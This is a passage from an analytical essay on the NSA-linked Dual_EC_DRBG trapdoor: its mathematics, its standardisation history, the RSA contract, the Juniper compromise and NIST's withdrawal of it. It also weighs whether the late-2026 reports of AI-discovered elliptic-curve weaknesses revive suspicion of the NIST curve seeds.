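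e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, so an attacker who computes sP can predict everything the generator produces from then on, even without learning s itself.

The toy curve with 29 points is small enough to show this. Suppose P = (0, 2) and Q = (9, 11), so e is 5, and the generator drops no bits. If the state is 3, then 3Q = (10, 18), so the generator outputs 10. Since 3P = (11, 9), the next state is 11.

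An eavesdropper who sees the 10 finds the two points with that x-coordinate, (10, 5) and (10, 18). Multiplying them by 5 gives (11, 14) and (11, 9). Both have the x-coordinate 11, so the state is 11 whichever point was the right one. The eavesdropper can then calculate 11Q = (14, 5) and predict that the next output will be 14.

On P-256, an outsider would have to solve a discrete logarithm problem to find e. The designer can instead choose e first and calculate Q from it, which takes one multiplication and no search. This creates a true "nobody but us" backdoor, with e as the secret number.

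The 16 missing bits hardly hinder an attacker, who can try all 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values. *The Twisted Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator* (Mui, Tang and Walsh, 2025) explains that each guess leads to a possible state, and that a few more bits of output show which one is correct. If the generator had dropped 128 bits, the attacker would have had to try 2¹²⁸ values, which is as much work as breaking P-256 itself.

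Researchers had an independent reason to want shorter output. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, told NIST that the output was measurably biased and called the generator flawed. Two months later Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko in Eindhoven could tell the output from true randomness 54.9% of the time, after two and a half hours on an ordinary computer. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the bias was small, but a good generator should have no detectable bias. Outputting far fewer bits would have both stopped their attack and closed the trapdoor. NIST standardised the generator that June without shortening the output.

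### Where did Q come from?

No public account explains the choice of Q in a way anyone can check. The most informative document is an email of 27 October 2004. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer working on the standard, had asked Don Johnson where Q came from. Johnson, apparently the same man who welcomed the NIST curves on sci.crypt in 1999, had presented the generator at a NIST workshop that July.

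Johnson replied that Q was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". If he was right, someone at the NSA had that private key at least briefly, and its inverse is e, which opens the trapdoor. An honest designer could have deleted the private key, but nobody outside the NSA could have known whether that had happened.

He added that Q could have been generated like another standard base point, "but NSA kyboshed this idea". He also said he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey said in 2014 that he hadn't understood at the time why this mattered.

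The idea that the agency blocked, hashing a seed and using the result as the x-coordinate of Q, would have removed the trapdoor. X9.62 derives the coefficient b in much the same way. A designer couldn't cheat by trying many seeds, as they could with a curve, because each seed gives a point whose e is unknown, and finding it means solving another discrete logarithm problem. So even a seed nobody could explain would have been reassuring here, as long as P was fixed beforehand, and P had been in print since the 1990s.

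Kelsey later reported that the NSA said it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". The agency said it wanted to keep them so that devices already using them could get government certification, and that it was reasonable to let other users generate their own.

NIST added instructions for generating new points, but advised against doing so. Products that used their own points could not be certified, so most companies had a strong reason to keep the NSA's Q.

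Richard George, a former technical director on the NSA's defensive side, gave a more innocent account in May 2014. He said the agency had wanted the generator in the standard for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow and ugly. His account is possible but doesn't explain why the NSA stopped Johnson from discussing a safer Q. Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public NSA comment on that.

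### From draft to warning

The NSA's points were already circulating by 2003. That year the international standards body ISO had nearly finished its own standard for random-number generators, and 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved it. The United States objected to the whole document and sent a 153-page replacement that included Dual_EC_DRBG. ISO adopted the generator in 2005.

Outsiders found the trapdoor quickly. By January 2005, Dan Brown of Certicom and his colleague Scott Vanstone, who also co-wrote the ECDSA paper, had described it in a patent application. They proposed ways to use the trapdoor to give law enforcement access, and ways to avoid it. The US patent office sent the application to the Defense Department for a secrecy review, so Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the NSA knew about the trapdoor by April 2005 at the latest. The application became public in July 2006,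 a month after NIST published the standard, but hardly anyone noticed.

Niels Ferguson of Microsoft also reported the problem to the ANSI committee in 2005. In August 2007 he and his colleague Dan Shumow presented it to hundreds of cryptographers at a conference in Santa Barbara. They showed that whoever had generated P and Q could have kept a key, and called this the "possibility of a back door", but they didn't accuse the NSA of anything.

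Schneier responded that November with an article in *Wired* telling readers not to use the generator under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and kept the generator in the standard. But NIST should have required evidence that nobody had the numbers, since anyone who kept them secret would leave no trace of having them. Dropping the generator would also have inconvenienced users very little, because the standard had three others.

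NIST had also changed the generator in March 2007, in a way that helped anyone with the key. The 2006 version let programs mix extra data, such as the time, into the state before each request, which often broke the link between a visible output and the next state. The new version added a step that restored the link, officially to protect earlier output if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues argue that a simpler and faster change would have done this without repairing the trapdoor. This is suggestive, but standards committees also make clumsy choices for innocent reasons.

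### What the leaked documents added

Until September 2013, the public case against the generator was that the NSA could have put a trapdoor in it. Then the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents from Edward Snowden. ProPublica's version, *Revealed*, describes a project codenamed Bullrun, which included efforts to weaken the encryption standards that software developers use.

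The *New York Times* reported that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA engineered the weakness. The agency wrote the standard and pushed it on the international group, which it privately called "a challenge in finesse".

The report described a 2006 standard with a fatal weakness that two Microsoft cryptographers discovered in 2007, but it did not name Dual_EC_DRBG. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) take this to refer to Shumow and Ferguson's talk, and no other standard fits the description. But the newspapers quoted only a few words from the memos, so readers depend on the newspapers' interpretation of the rest.

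Nobody outside the NSA has produced the number e either, which would be the most direct proof. The case against Dual_EC_DRBG rests on several kinds of evidence that support each other: the mathematics, Johnson's email, the memos and the money the NSA spent to get the generator used.

### The RSA contract

In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had a secret $10 million contract with RSA, one of the best-known computer security companies (Menn, 2013, *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*). In return, RSA made Dual_EC_DRBG the default generator in BSafe, a toolkit that other companies built into their products. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year. Menn's sources were two people familiar with the contract.

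Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, examined a statement in which RSA "categorically" denied making a secret contract to include a "known flawed" generator. ASIS's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014) records that the company also said it had never made a contract "with the intention of weakening RSA's products".

These denials concern what RSA knew and intended, so they leave open the possibility that the company took the money without knowing about the trapdoor. Several current and former employees told Menn that government officials had misled RSA by presenting the generator as a secure advance. "They did not show their true hand," one person said of the NSA.

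That defence is more convincing for the original decision than for the years after 2007. Shumow and Ferguson's warning was public by then, but RSA kept the generator as its default until September 2013.

### Could anyone have used it against real products?

A trapdoor that works in theory can fail in practice if an attacker doesn't see enough consecutive output. Ten researchers, including Bernstein and Lange, tested this for TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (2014). They didn't know the NSA's e, so they replaced the points in four software libraries with their own, for which they knew e. Then they measured how long a 16-processor cluster took to recover the generator's state.

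| Library | Time needed, at most |
|---|---|
| RSA BSafe for C | 0.04 minutes (about 2 seconds) |
| RSA BSafe for Java | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | 63 minutes, or about 3 hours with only one connection to work from |
| OpenSSL, after repair | From about 1 second to 83 minutes or more, depending on what the attacker already knows |

The differences come from details largely unrelated to the generator. RSA's C library happened to send 30 bytes from one block of output, so only the 16 dropped bits were missing. The Java version revealed 28 bytes, which left 32 bits to guess. OpenSSL mixed in the time and a counter, which the attacker also had to guess. Its version of the generator had a bug that made it fail its self-test, so probably nobody had ever used it.

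An attacker with the key could also decrypt connections recorded earlier. About 1,000 processors would have finished most of these attacks within a minute, so the computation would not have been a serious obstacle for an intelligence agency.

In May 2014, George challenged critics to generate their own points and show that the attack worked "in real life". He said no one had done it yet, but the researchers had posted their results the month before.

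There were also four proposals between 2006 and 2010 to make TLS reveal more random output. One of them, Extended Random, would have cut the typical work of an attack from about 2³¹ steps to 2¹⁵. Margaret Salter of the NSA co-wrote it in 2008, with funding from the Defense Department. The department's stated reason, which Bernstein and colleagues found unconvincing, was that public random values should be at least twice as long as the security level. Solinas co-wrote another of the proposals in 2009. None became a standard, though RSA offered Extended Random as an option in BSafe.

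### Juniper

The clearest known abuse of the generator involved a key that belonged to someone other than the NSA. Juniper Networks makes equipment for virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between offices or between an employee and an employer. In October 2008 it added Dual_EC_DRBG to the software for its NetScreen devices, but replaced the NSA's Q with its own.

Juniper's engineers knew that some experts considered the generator backdoored, according to Bloomberg News' *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021). A former senior intelligence official and three employees told the reporters that the Defense Department, a major customer, had insisted on the generator and tied some future contracts to its use. The department declined to discuss this.

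Juniper said in 2013 that it had two safeguards, which were using its own points and feeding the output through another generator before anything left the device. Checkoway and his co-authors reverse-engineered the software and found that the second safeguard had never worked, because a programming mistake made the device skip the other generator and send out raw Dual_EC output. The 2008 release had also lengthened the random values that the device sent unencrypted, from 20 bytes to 32. With 20, an attacker would have had too little output to recover the state.

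In 2012 intruders changed Juniper's source code, replacing its Q with another and adjusting a self-test so that it would still pass. Anyone who knew the e for the new Q could then decrypt traffic from devices running the altered software. Juniper didn't announce this until December 2015.

Checkoway and colleagues bought one of the devices, installed a Q whose key they knew, and set up three VPN connections with different settings. They decrypted all three using only the recorded traffic from each.

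A conversation collected in ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015) compared the affair to a burglary in which Juniper had used a backdoored generator "but changed the locks", and then someone broke in and changed them again. The comparison assumes that Juniper's first change made the generator safer, which nobody can confirm because Juniper has never explained how it generated its own Q. Someone may have held the backdoor key for that Q as well.

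Bloomberg News attributes the 2012 change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing an internal document and two people involved in Juniper's investigation. CyberScoop noted that the US government had published no assessment of who was responsible. No one has identified a customer whose traffic the intruders read. The NSA told a senator's staff in 2018 that it had a "lessons learned" report, then said it could not find the report.

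The intruders' change was hard to notice because Q affects only the device's own random numbers, so two devices with different values of Q can still communicate. If intruders had replaced the coefficient b of P-256 instead, the device could no longer have used the curve with anyone else's software. "Nobody but us" was a poor description of the generator, because the secret key kept outsiders from using the NSA's trapdoor but not from installing their own.

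### NIST withdraws the generator

In September 2013, within days of the newspaper reports, NIST recommended against using the generator and reopened the standard for public comment. It also said it "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard" (The Washington Times, 2013). In 2014 it withdrew the generator but kept the standard's other three. NIST later told Bloomberg News that it "no longer had full trust in the base assumptions" behind the generator's security.

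The agency also reviewed its approval of the generator, and in 2014 published old emails and comments, including Johnson's message about Q. Kelsey told its outside advisers that the NSA had provided the generator. His notes in an internal draft, released after a freedom-of-information request, show that NIST had little ability to judge it. He wrote "I'm really blowing smoke here" next to a passage on the generator's security, and asked for help from someone who understood the attacks. In another note he asked "one of the NSA guys" to check the text.

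In July 2014, the advisers recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and be able to reject the NSA's advice when it had reason to. By law, NIST must consult the NSA on these standards.

The review helps to explain how a bad constant could get through. It found nothing about how the NSA had made the seeds.

### The two cases side by side

| | Curve seeds | Dual_EC_DRBG |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a known trapdoor mechanism? | No. A rigged seed would need a class of weak curves that outsiders don't know | Yes. Anyone who knows e can predict the output |
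| Could the constants hide a secret relation? | Very unlikely, with about 30 bits of freedom | Easily. The designer picks e and calculates Q |
| Do documents point to sabotage? | None that are public | Yes. Newspapers quoted NSA memos, and Johnson's email shows that the agency blocked a safer Q |
| Has anyone explained the constants? | Yes, for all five NIST curves, since October 2026 | No. The NSA said only that its method was "secure" and "classified" |
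| Has anyone abused them in practice? | No known case | Yes, at Juniper, but with the intruders' Q instead of the NSA's |

The first row shows the most important difference. Researchers knew from 2005 that a key to Dual_EC_DRBG existed, but not who had it, whereas they never knew whether there was anything to find in the curves.

This also makes an explanation of Q less reassuring than an explanation of the seeds. Valsorda could limit the risk from the seeds by counting the designer's choices, because a dishonest designer would have had to search for a seed that gave a weak curve. Counting choices would not limit the risk from Q, because a designer who picks e first and computes Q from it needs only one choice.

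### "The NSA did it once, so it did it here"

This argument has some merit, because Dual_EC_DRBG shows that the NSA was willing to put a trapdoor in an American standard, steer that standard through ANSI, NIST and ISO, and pay a company to use it.

One argument for trusting the curves is that they came from the NSA's defensive side. Cryptography Engineering's *On NSA* (2013) explains that this side does much of its work through NIST. Dual_EC_DRBG came through the same channels, so the argument no longer counts for much on its own.

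Solinas supplied the curve seeds and later co-wrote a proposal for longer public random values, which would have made Dual_EC_DRBG easier to exploit. But nothing public shows that he knew about the trapdoor. Longer values are harmless when the generator is sound, and he could have proposed them for the reason the Defense Department gave.

The argument fails because the NSA needed the ability to rig a seed as well as the willingness, and Dual_EC_DRBG is no evidence of that ability. Its trapdoor relies on algebra that any elliptic-curve specialist knows, and Certicom's researchers described it within months of the generator's first public presentation. The trapdoor therefore doesn't suggest that the NSA knew of a class of weak curves.

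Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone in 2012 thought there was a 10% chance that the NSA would rig a curve if it could, and raised this to 100% after reading about Dual_EC_DRBG. Suppose they also thought there was a one in 1,000 chance that the agency knew of a weakness common enough to reach by varying the clock time. Their estimate of the chance of a rigged curve would rise tenfold, from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, but further evidence of NSA misconduct elsewhere could not raise it above that.

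Before October 2026, the second number was harder to limit because the designer might have searched through far more seeds, so evidence about the agency's character deserved more weight. Now that the seeds have an explanation, that evidence adds little.

Dual_EC_DRBG may count slightly in the curves' favour. The NSA has sole use of its trapdoor only as long as nobody else can compute discrete logarithms on P-256. If the NSA had known that P-256 was weak, it would also have known that a rival who discovered the weakness could calculate e and use the trapdoor too. An agency that wanted sole access therefore had a reason to choose a curve it believed to be strong. This is only weak evidence, because the NSA may have been confident that no rival would find the weakness, or different teams may have worked on the curves and the generator without sharing what they knew.

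### Does clearing the seeds clear the NSA?

The evidence about Dual_EC_DRBG, including Johnson's email, the memos and the RSA contract, never depended on the curves, so Claude's tracing of the seeds doesn't change it. We also can't infer how somebody chose Q from a programmer's use of the clock a few years earlier, in 1997.

The seeds do count against the broader claim that every unexplained constant from the NSA must be a trap, because they turned out to have an ordinary source. But they are only one example. In 2007 neither the seeds nor Q had a public explanation, and people who relied on the NSA's good faith would have accepted both.

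To clear Q as well, the NSA would have to show that nobody could have known e, for instance by producing a seed that hashes to Q. Johnson's description suggests that no such seed exists. If so, a full account of how the agency generated Q might only confirm that it once had the key, and outsiders would still have to take its word that the key had been deleted.

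## Do the weaknesses reported in December 2026 revive the suspicion?

The reported weaknesses mostly do not revive the suspicion of a backdoor. In December 2026, US officials and two AI companies disclosed weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, apparently including elliptic curves of P-256's size. No official source has linked these weaknesses to the seeds, and a weakness shared by all curves of that size would have nothing to do with how the NSA chose one. But the news has renewed a different suspicion, that the NSA privately knew of such a weakness for years.

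### What is public

The first announcements came on 2 December. The White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA, and CISA, which helps protect civilian networks, said jointly that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The NSA separately urged the people who run classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Neither document names an affected algorithm. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the government's push the same day, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

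Two days earlier Anthropic had published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, and it was unclear whether the warning was about that research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 3 December that it was not. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, who told journalists that the discovery affected other algorithms and was both "new" and "valid". Whitehouse had learned of it from the centre's US partner through classified channels. He would not identify the algorithms, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

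NIST also issued a statement on 3 December. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST named no algorithms in it but promised a faster timetable for retiring older ones.

Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published the same day, was the clearest public sign that P-256 was involved. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys. A certificate authority signs websites' certificates, so anyone who recovered its private key could impersonate other people's sites. Sites whose certificates depend on an authority's P-256 key will need new ones, or Chrome will show their visitors a full-page warning. Google also encouraged sites to move their own keys off P-256 but set no deadline. It mentioned "emerging attacks" but did not describe any or mention the seeds.

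On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They wrote that the weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". The companies did not name any algorithm or curve, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

The New York Times reported more on 7 December, citing unnamed sources. According to a summary of the report in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026), the weakness affects elliptic-curve cryptography, or at least a "weaker version" of it. Reportedly, Anthropic had known about it since at least October and OpenAI replicated the finding in November. Its severity is still unclear.

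Several well-known people have said more than the official statements, but they disagree. Soghoian reports that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and the older RSA system were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, first wrote that the NSA's call had surprised him because the post-quantum algorithms are relatively new. He later added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, though he warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

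The claim from Schneier's source, as Soghoian relays it, is about how strong the curve is, not who picked the constants or why, so it doesn't vindicate his 2013 statement that he no longer trusted the constants.

### A weak curve and a planted constant

A general weakness in elliptic curves would affect P-256 regardless of who made the curve or which seed they used. To rig a curve, somebody has to choose the seed for the curve it produces. The October result limited how much of this selection the NSA could have done, but it could not show that the discrete logarithm problem on P-256 is hard, because a seed chosen without regard to the curve can still produce a weak one.

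The seeds would matter again if the weakness affected some curves but not others of the same size. The likely explanation for P-256 being among the weak ones would then depend on how common the weakness was. The table compares a designer who took the first seed with one who searched all of the roughly one billion seeds in Valsorda's count.

| Share of acceptable curves with the weakness | Chance that P-256 has it, if nobody searched | Chance that P-256 has it, if the designer searched for it |
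|---|---|---|
| All | Certain | Certain |
| Half | 1 in 2 | Practically certain |
| One in a million | 1 in a million | Practically certain |
| One in a trillion | 1 in a trillion | About 1 in 1,000 |

In the first row, learning that P-256 is weak reveals nothing about the designer, and in the second it reveals very little. A discovery like the one in the third row would revive the suspicion, despite the traced seeds. If somebody showed that P-256 had a flaw found in only one curve in a million, luck would be a poor explanation, and a search by clock time could easily have found such a curve.

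Nothing public suggests a flaw of that kind. The New York Times's phrase "weaker version of ECC" is vague and could mean curves with shorter keys. When the details come out, the first thing to check will be whether the weakness is just as common among curves that the NSA had no part in choosing, such as Curve25519 or newly generated curves over P-256's prime. If it is, the seeds are irrelevant.

No official source says that the weakness depends on the NIST constants. None of the three agencies, the NSA, Google or the two AI companies mentions seeds, coefficients or base points in its statement. The phrase "in the underlying mathematics" could still describe a rigged curve, because the existence of a rare class of weak curves would also be a mathematical fact. However, Anthropic and OpenAI add that the post-quantum standards are not affected because they "rely on different math principles",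 which fits a general weakness better than a few bad constants.

The recommended remedies are also consistent with a general weakness. If the NSA's seeds were the problem, the simplest fix would be to switch to a curve of the same size with a different origin, and none of these organisations suggests that. Google does recommend a key-agreement method that uses Curve25519, but the method combines the curve with a post-quantum algorithm, and an attacker would have to break both.

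The December news weakens one older argument for trusting the seeds. Koblitz and Menezes thought researchers would probably have noticed any large class of weak curves by then. If the reports are right, researchers overlooked a weakness in elliptic curves for decades, until AI models found it. Bernstein and Lange's reply, that few people were really looking, seems stronger than it did in October. The 30-bit count never ruled out a common weakness, and that possibility is now somewhat harder to dismiss.

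### Why the NSA still recommends P-384

For systems that can't yet use post-quantum algorithms, the NSA's December advisory points to CNSA 1.0, the agency's 2015 list of approved algorithms. The list includes P-384, along with RSA and an older key-agreement method, both using numbers of at least 3,072 bits. The program that produced the seed for P-256 also produced the seed for P-384, in a run started two weeks later.

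This looks reassuring, because an agency that had just learned of a danger in the NIST seeds would be unlikely to direct classified traffic to another curve made by the same program. The NSA is keeping P-384 and P-521, which both have its own seeds. The advisory tells operators to look for "elliptic curves other than P-384 or P-521" and for EdDSA, a signature system that normally uses a form of Curve25519, which has no seed.

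But the list would probably look much the same whatever the agency knew. Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA, so both choices would be expected "with or without a new attack". Garrett (2026) explains in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm from each broad family, so the omission of Curve25519 also means little. Matishak and Martin (2026) add in *Feds* that the guidance doesn't describe the flagged algorithms as broken, and that the NSA had approved none of them for national security systems anyway.

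A dishonest agency would also have reasons to keep P-384 on the list. Removing it would draw attention to the seeds, and an agency that had rigged only P-256 could sincerely recommend P-384. The list is therefore only weak evidence that the seeds were chosen honestly, though it gives no reason to think they were rigged.

Valsorda and Hurst also disagree about whether the advisory reveals what the AI companies found. Valsorda reads it as an instruction to stop using 256-bit curves. Hurst, writing the same day, thought the wording fit several explanations. Chrome's decision and the New York Times report came later and support Valsorda's conclusion, but Hurst is right that the list alone could not have established it.

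### Did the NSA already know?

The suspicion that the NSA knew about a general weakness goes back to a 2015 policy change, described in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin. In 2005 the agency urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves. In 2015 it advised partners who had not yet moved against "making a significant expenditure to do so" and told them to prepare for quantum-resistant algorithms instead.

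The same August 2015 announcement dropped P-256 from the approved algorithms and brought back RSA. The NSA explained that research on quantum computers was progressing, so elliptic curves were "not the long term solution many once hoped". This puzzled cryptographers because a large quantum computer would break RSA too.

Koblitz and Menezes wrote *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* largely to make sense of this. They considered the official explanation, that the NSA was worried about quantum computers. They also considered whether it had found a better attack on elliptic curves, or had a political need to distance itself from them after the Dual_EC_DRBG scandal. Outsiders could not settle the matter.

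On 4 December 2026 Wang revived the second explanation. Wang suspects that the AI companies rediscovered a weakness in 256-bit curves that the NSA had known about since 2015 at the latest. This is conjecture, and Wang presents it as such. The argument relies on several oddities in the agency's behaviour:

- CNSA 1.0 requires 192 bits of security from elliptic curves but only 128 from RSA.
- The NSA told vendors not to bother switching to elliptic curves, although quantum computers were nowhere near able to break either system in 2015.
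- It opposed "hybrid" encryption, which combines an elliptic curve with a post-quantum algorithm. That would make sense if it knew that the curve added nothing.
- In December 2026 it still approved P-384, which Wang finds surprisingly confident for an agency that had only just heard about the attack.

Most of these have ordinary explanations. Suite B had allowed P-256 for information classified up to SECRET and required P-384 for TOP SECRET. CNSA 1.0 covered everything up to TOP SECRET with a single list, so the NSA may simply have kept the stronger curve. That doesn't explain why it accepted 128-bit security from RSA, but Wang quotes the practical reason the agency gave, which was that some legacy systems would "be around for much longer than we had planned".

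The advice to vendors also makes sense even if there was no secret attack. Without that advice, a company still using RSA in 2015 would have paid for two migrations, first to elliptic curves and then to post-quantum algorithms. The NSA has to worry about quantum computers long before they exist, because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them decades later. SMBlog notes that the agency has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more.

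The December advisory allows hybrids. Valsorda takes this as support for the idea that the NSA had opposed them only for simplicity. The support is mild because an agency that thought the curve was useless could also allow hybrids, as long as the post-quantum part was sound.

The NSA's approval of P-384 doesn't show much confidence in the curve either, since the agency offers it as a fallback while telling everyone to leave elliptic curves as quickly as possible. The agency may also have had more than a few weeks to study the problem, because the companies say they found it in "recent months" and reported it promptly.

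Wang wrongly says that NIST never carried out its 2017 plan to standardise Curve25519. NIST included the curve in its 2023 standard, so if the NSA was trying to steer the government away from 256-bit curves, it did not stop NIST from adding one.

Whitehouse's statement that the discovery is "new" contradicts Wang, but his information came from the American side, and an agency with a secret to protect would hardly have told him that it had known all along. Better evidence against Wang is that the NSA continued to allow P-384 for TOP SECRET information for more than a decade after 2015. That would have been a serious risk if the agency knew of a weakness in smaller curves that someone might extend, so Wang has to assume it was sure that nobody could extend it.

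The conjecture could be true, but there is little evidence for it. Soghoian writes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA knew. He also observes that the Snowden documents revealed very little about codebreaking, so the lack of any mention of such knowledge in them is not reassuring.

Even if Wang is right, the seeds are not implicated. The NSA could have known about a weakness in 2015 without knowing about it in 1997, when the program was running. And if the weakness affects all 256-bit curves, the NSA would have gained nothing by rigging P-256, because any honestly chosen curve of that size would have served it equally well. The accusation would then be that the agency kept quiet while the public used weak cryptography, which is serious but different from sabotaging a standard.

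### Valsorda's advice before and after

On 16 October, Valsorda recommended the NIST curves over Curve25519 because their seeds had been traced and the software that uses the curves had improved over the years. His 2 December warning about both P-256 and Curve25519 does not retract that recommendation.

When he compared designs in October, he assumed that the discrete logarithm problem was as hard as everyone believed, but by December he doubted this for every curve of about 256 bits.

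Anthropic's advice changed in a similar way. In its October post, it told readers that there was "no action to be taken". By December it was moving its own systems to post-quantum cryptography, with a target of the first half of 2027, several years ahead of its earlier plan. If the New York Times has the month right, Anthropic may already have known of the weakness when it published the post about the seeds, though the newspaper did not report which came first. The October advice was correct about the seeds, but readers could easily have taken it as reassurance about P-256 in general. The possible overlap does not affect the tracing, which anyone can still repeat.

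Valsorda now recommends two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for key agreement and ML-DSA for signatures. Where people can't yet use ML-DSA, he suggests 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as a stopgap, and 2,048-bit RSA if neither is available. So P-384, which has an NSA seed, is the only elliptic curve he still suggests using on its own.
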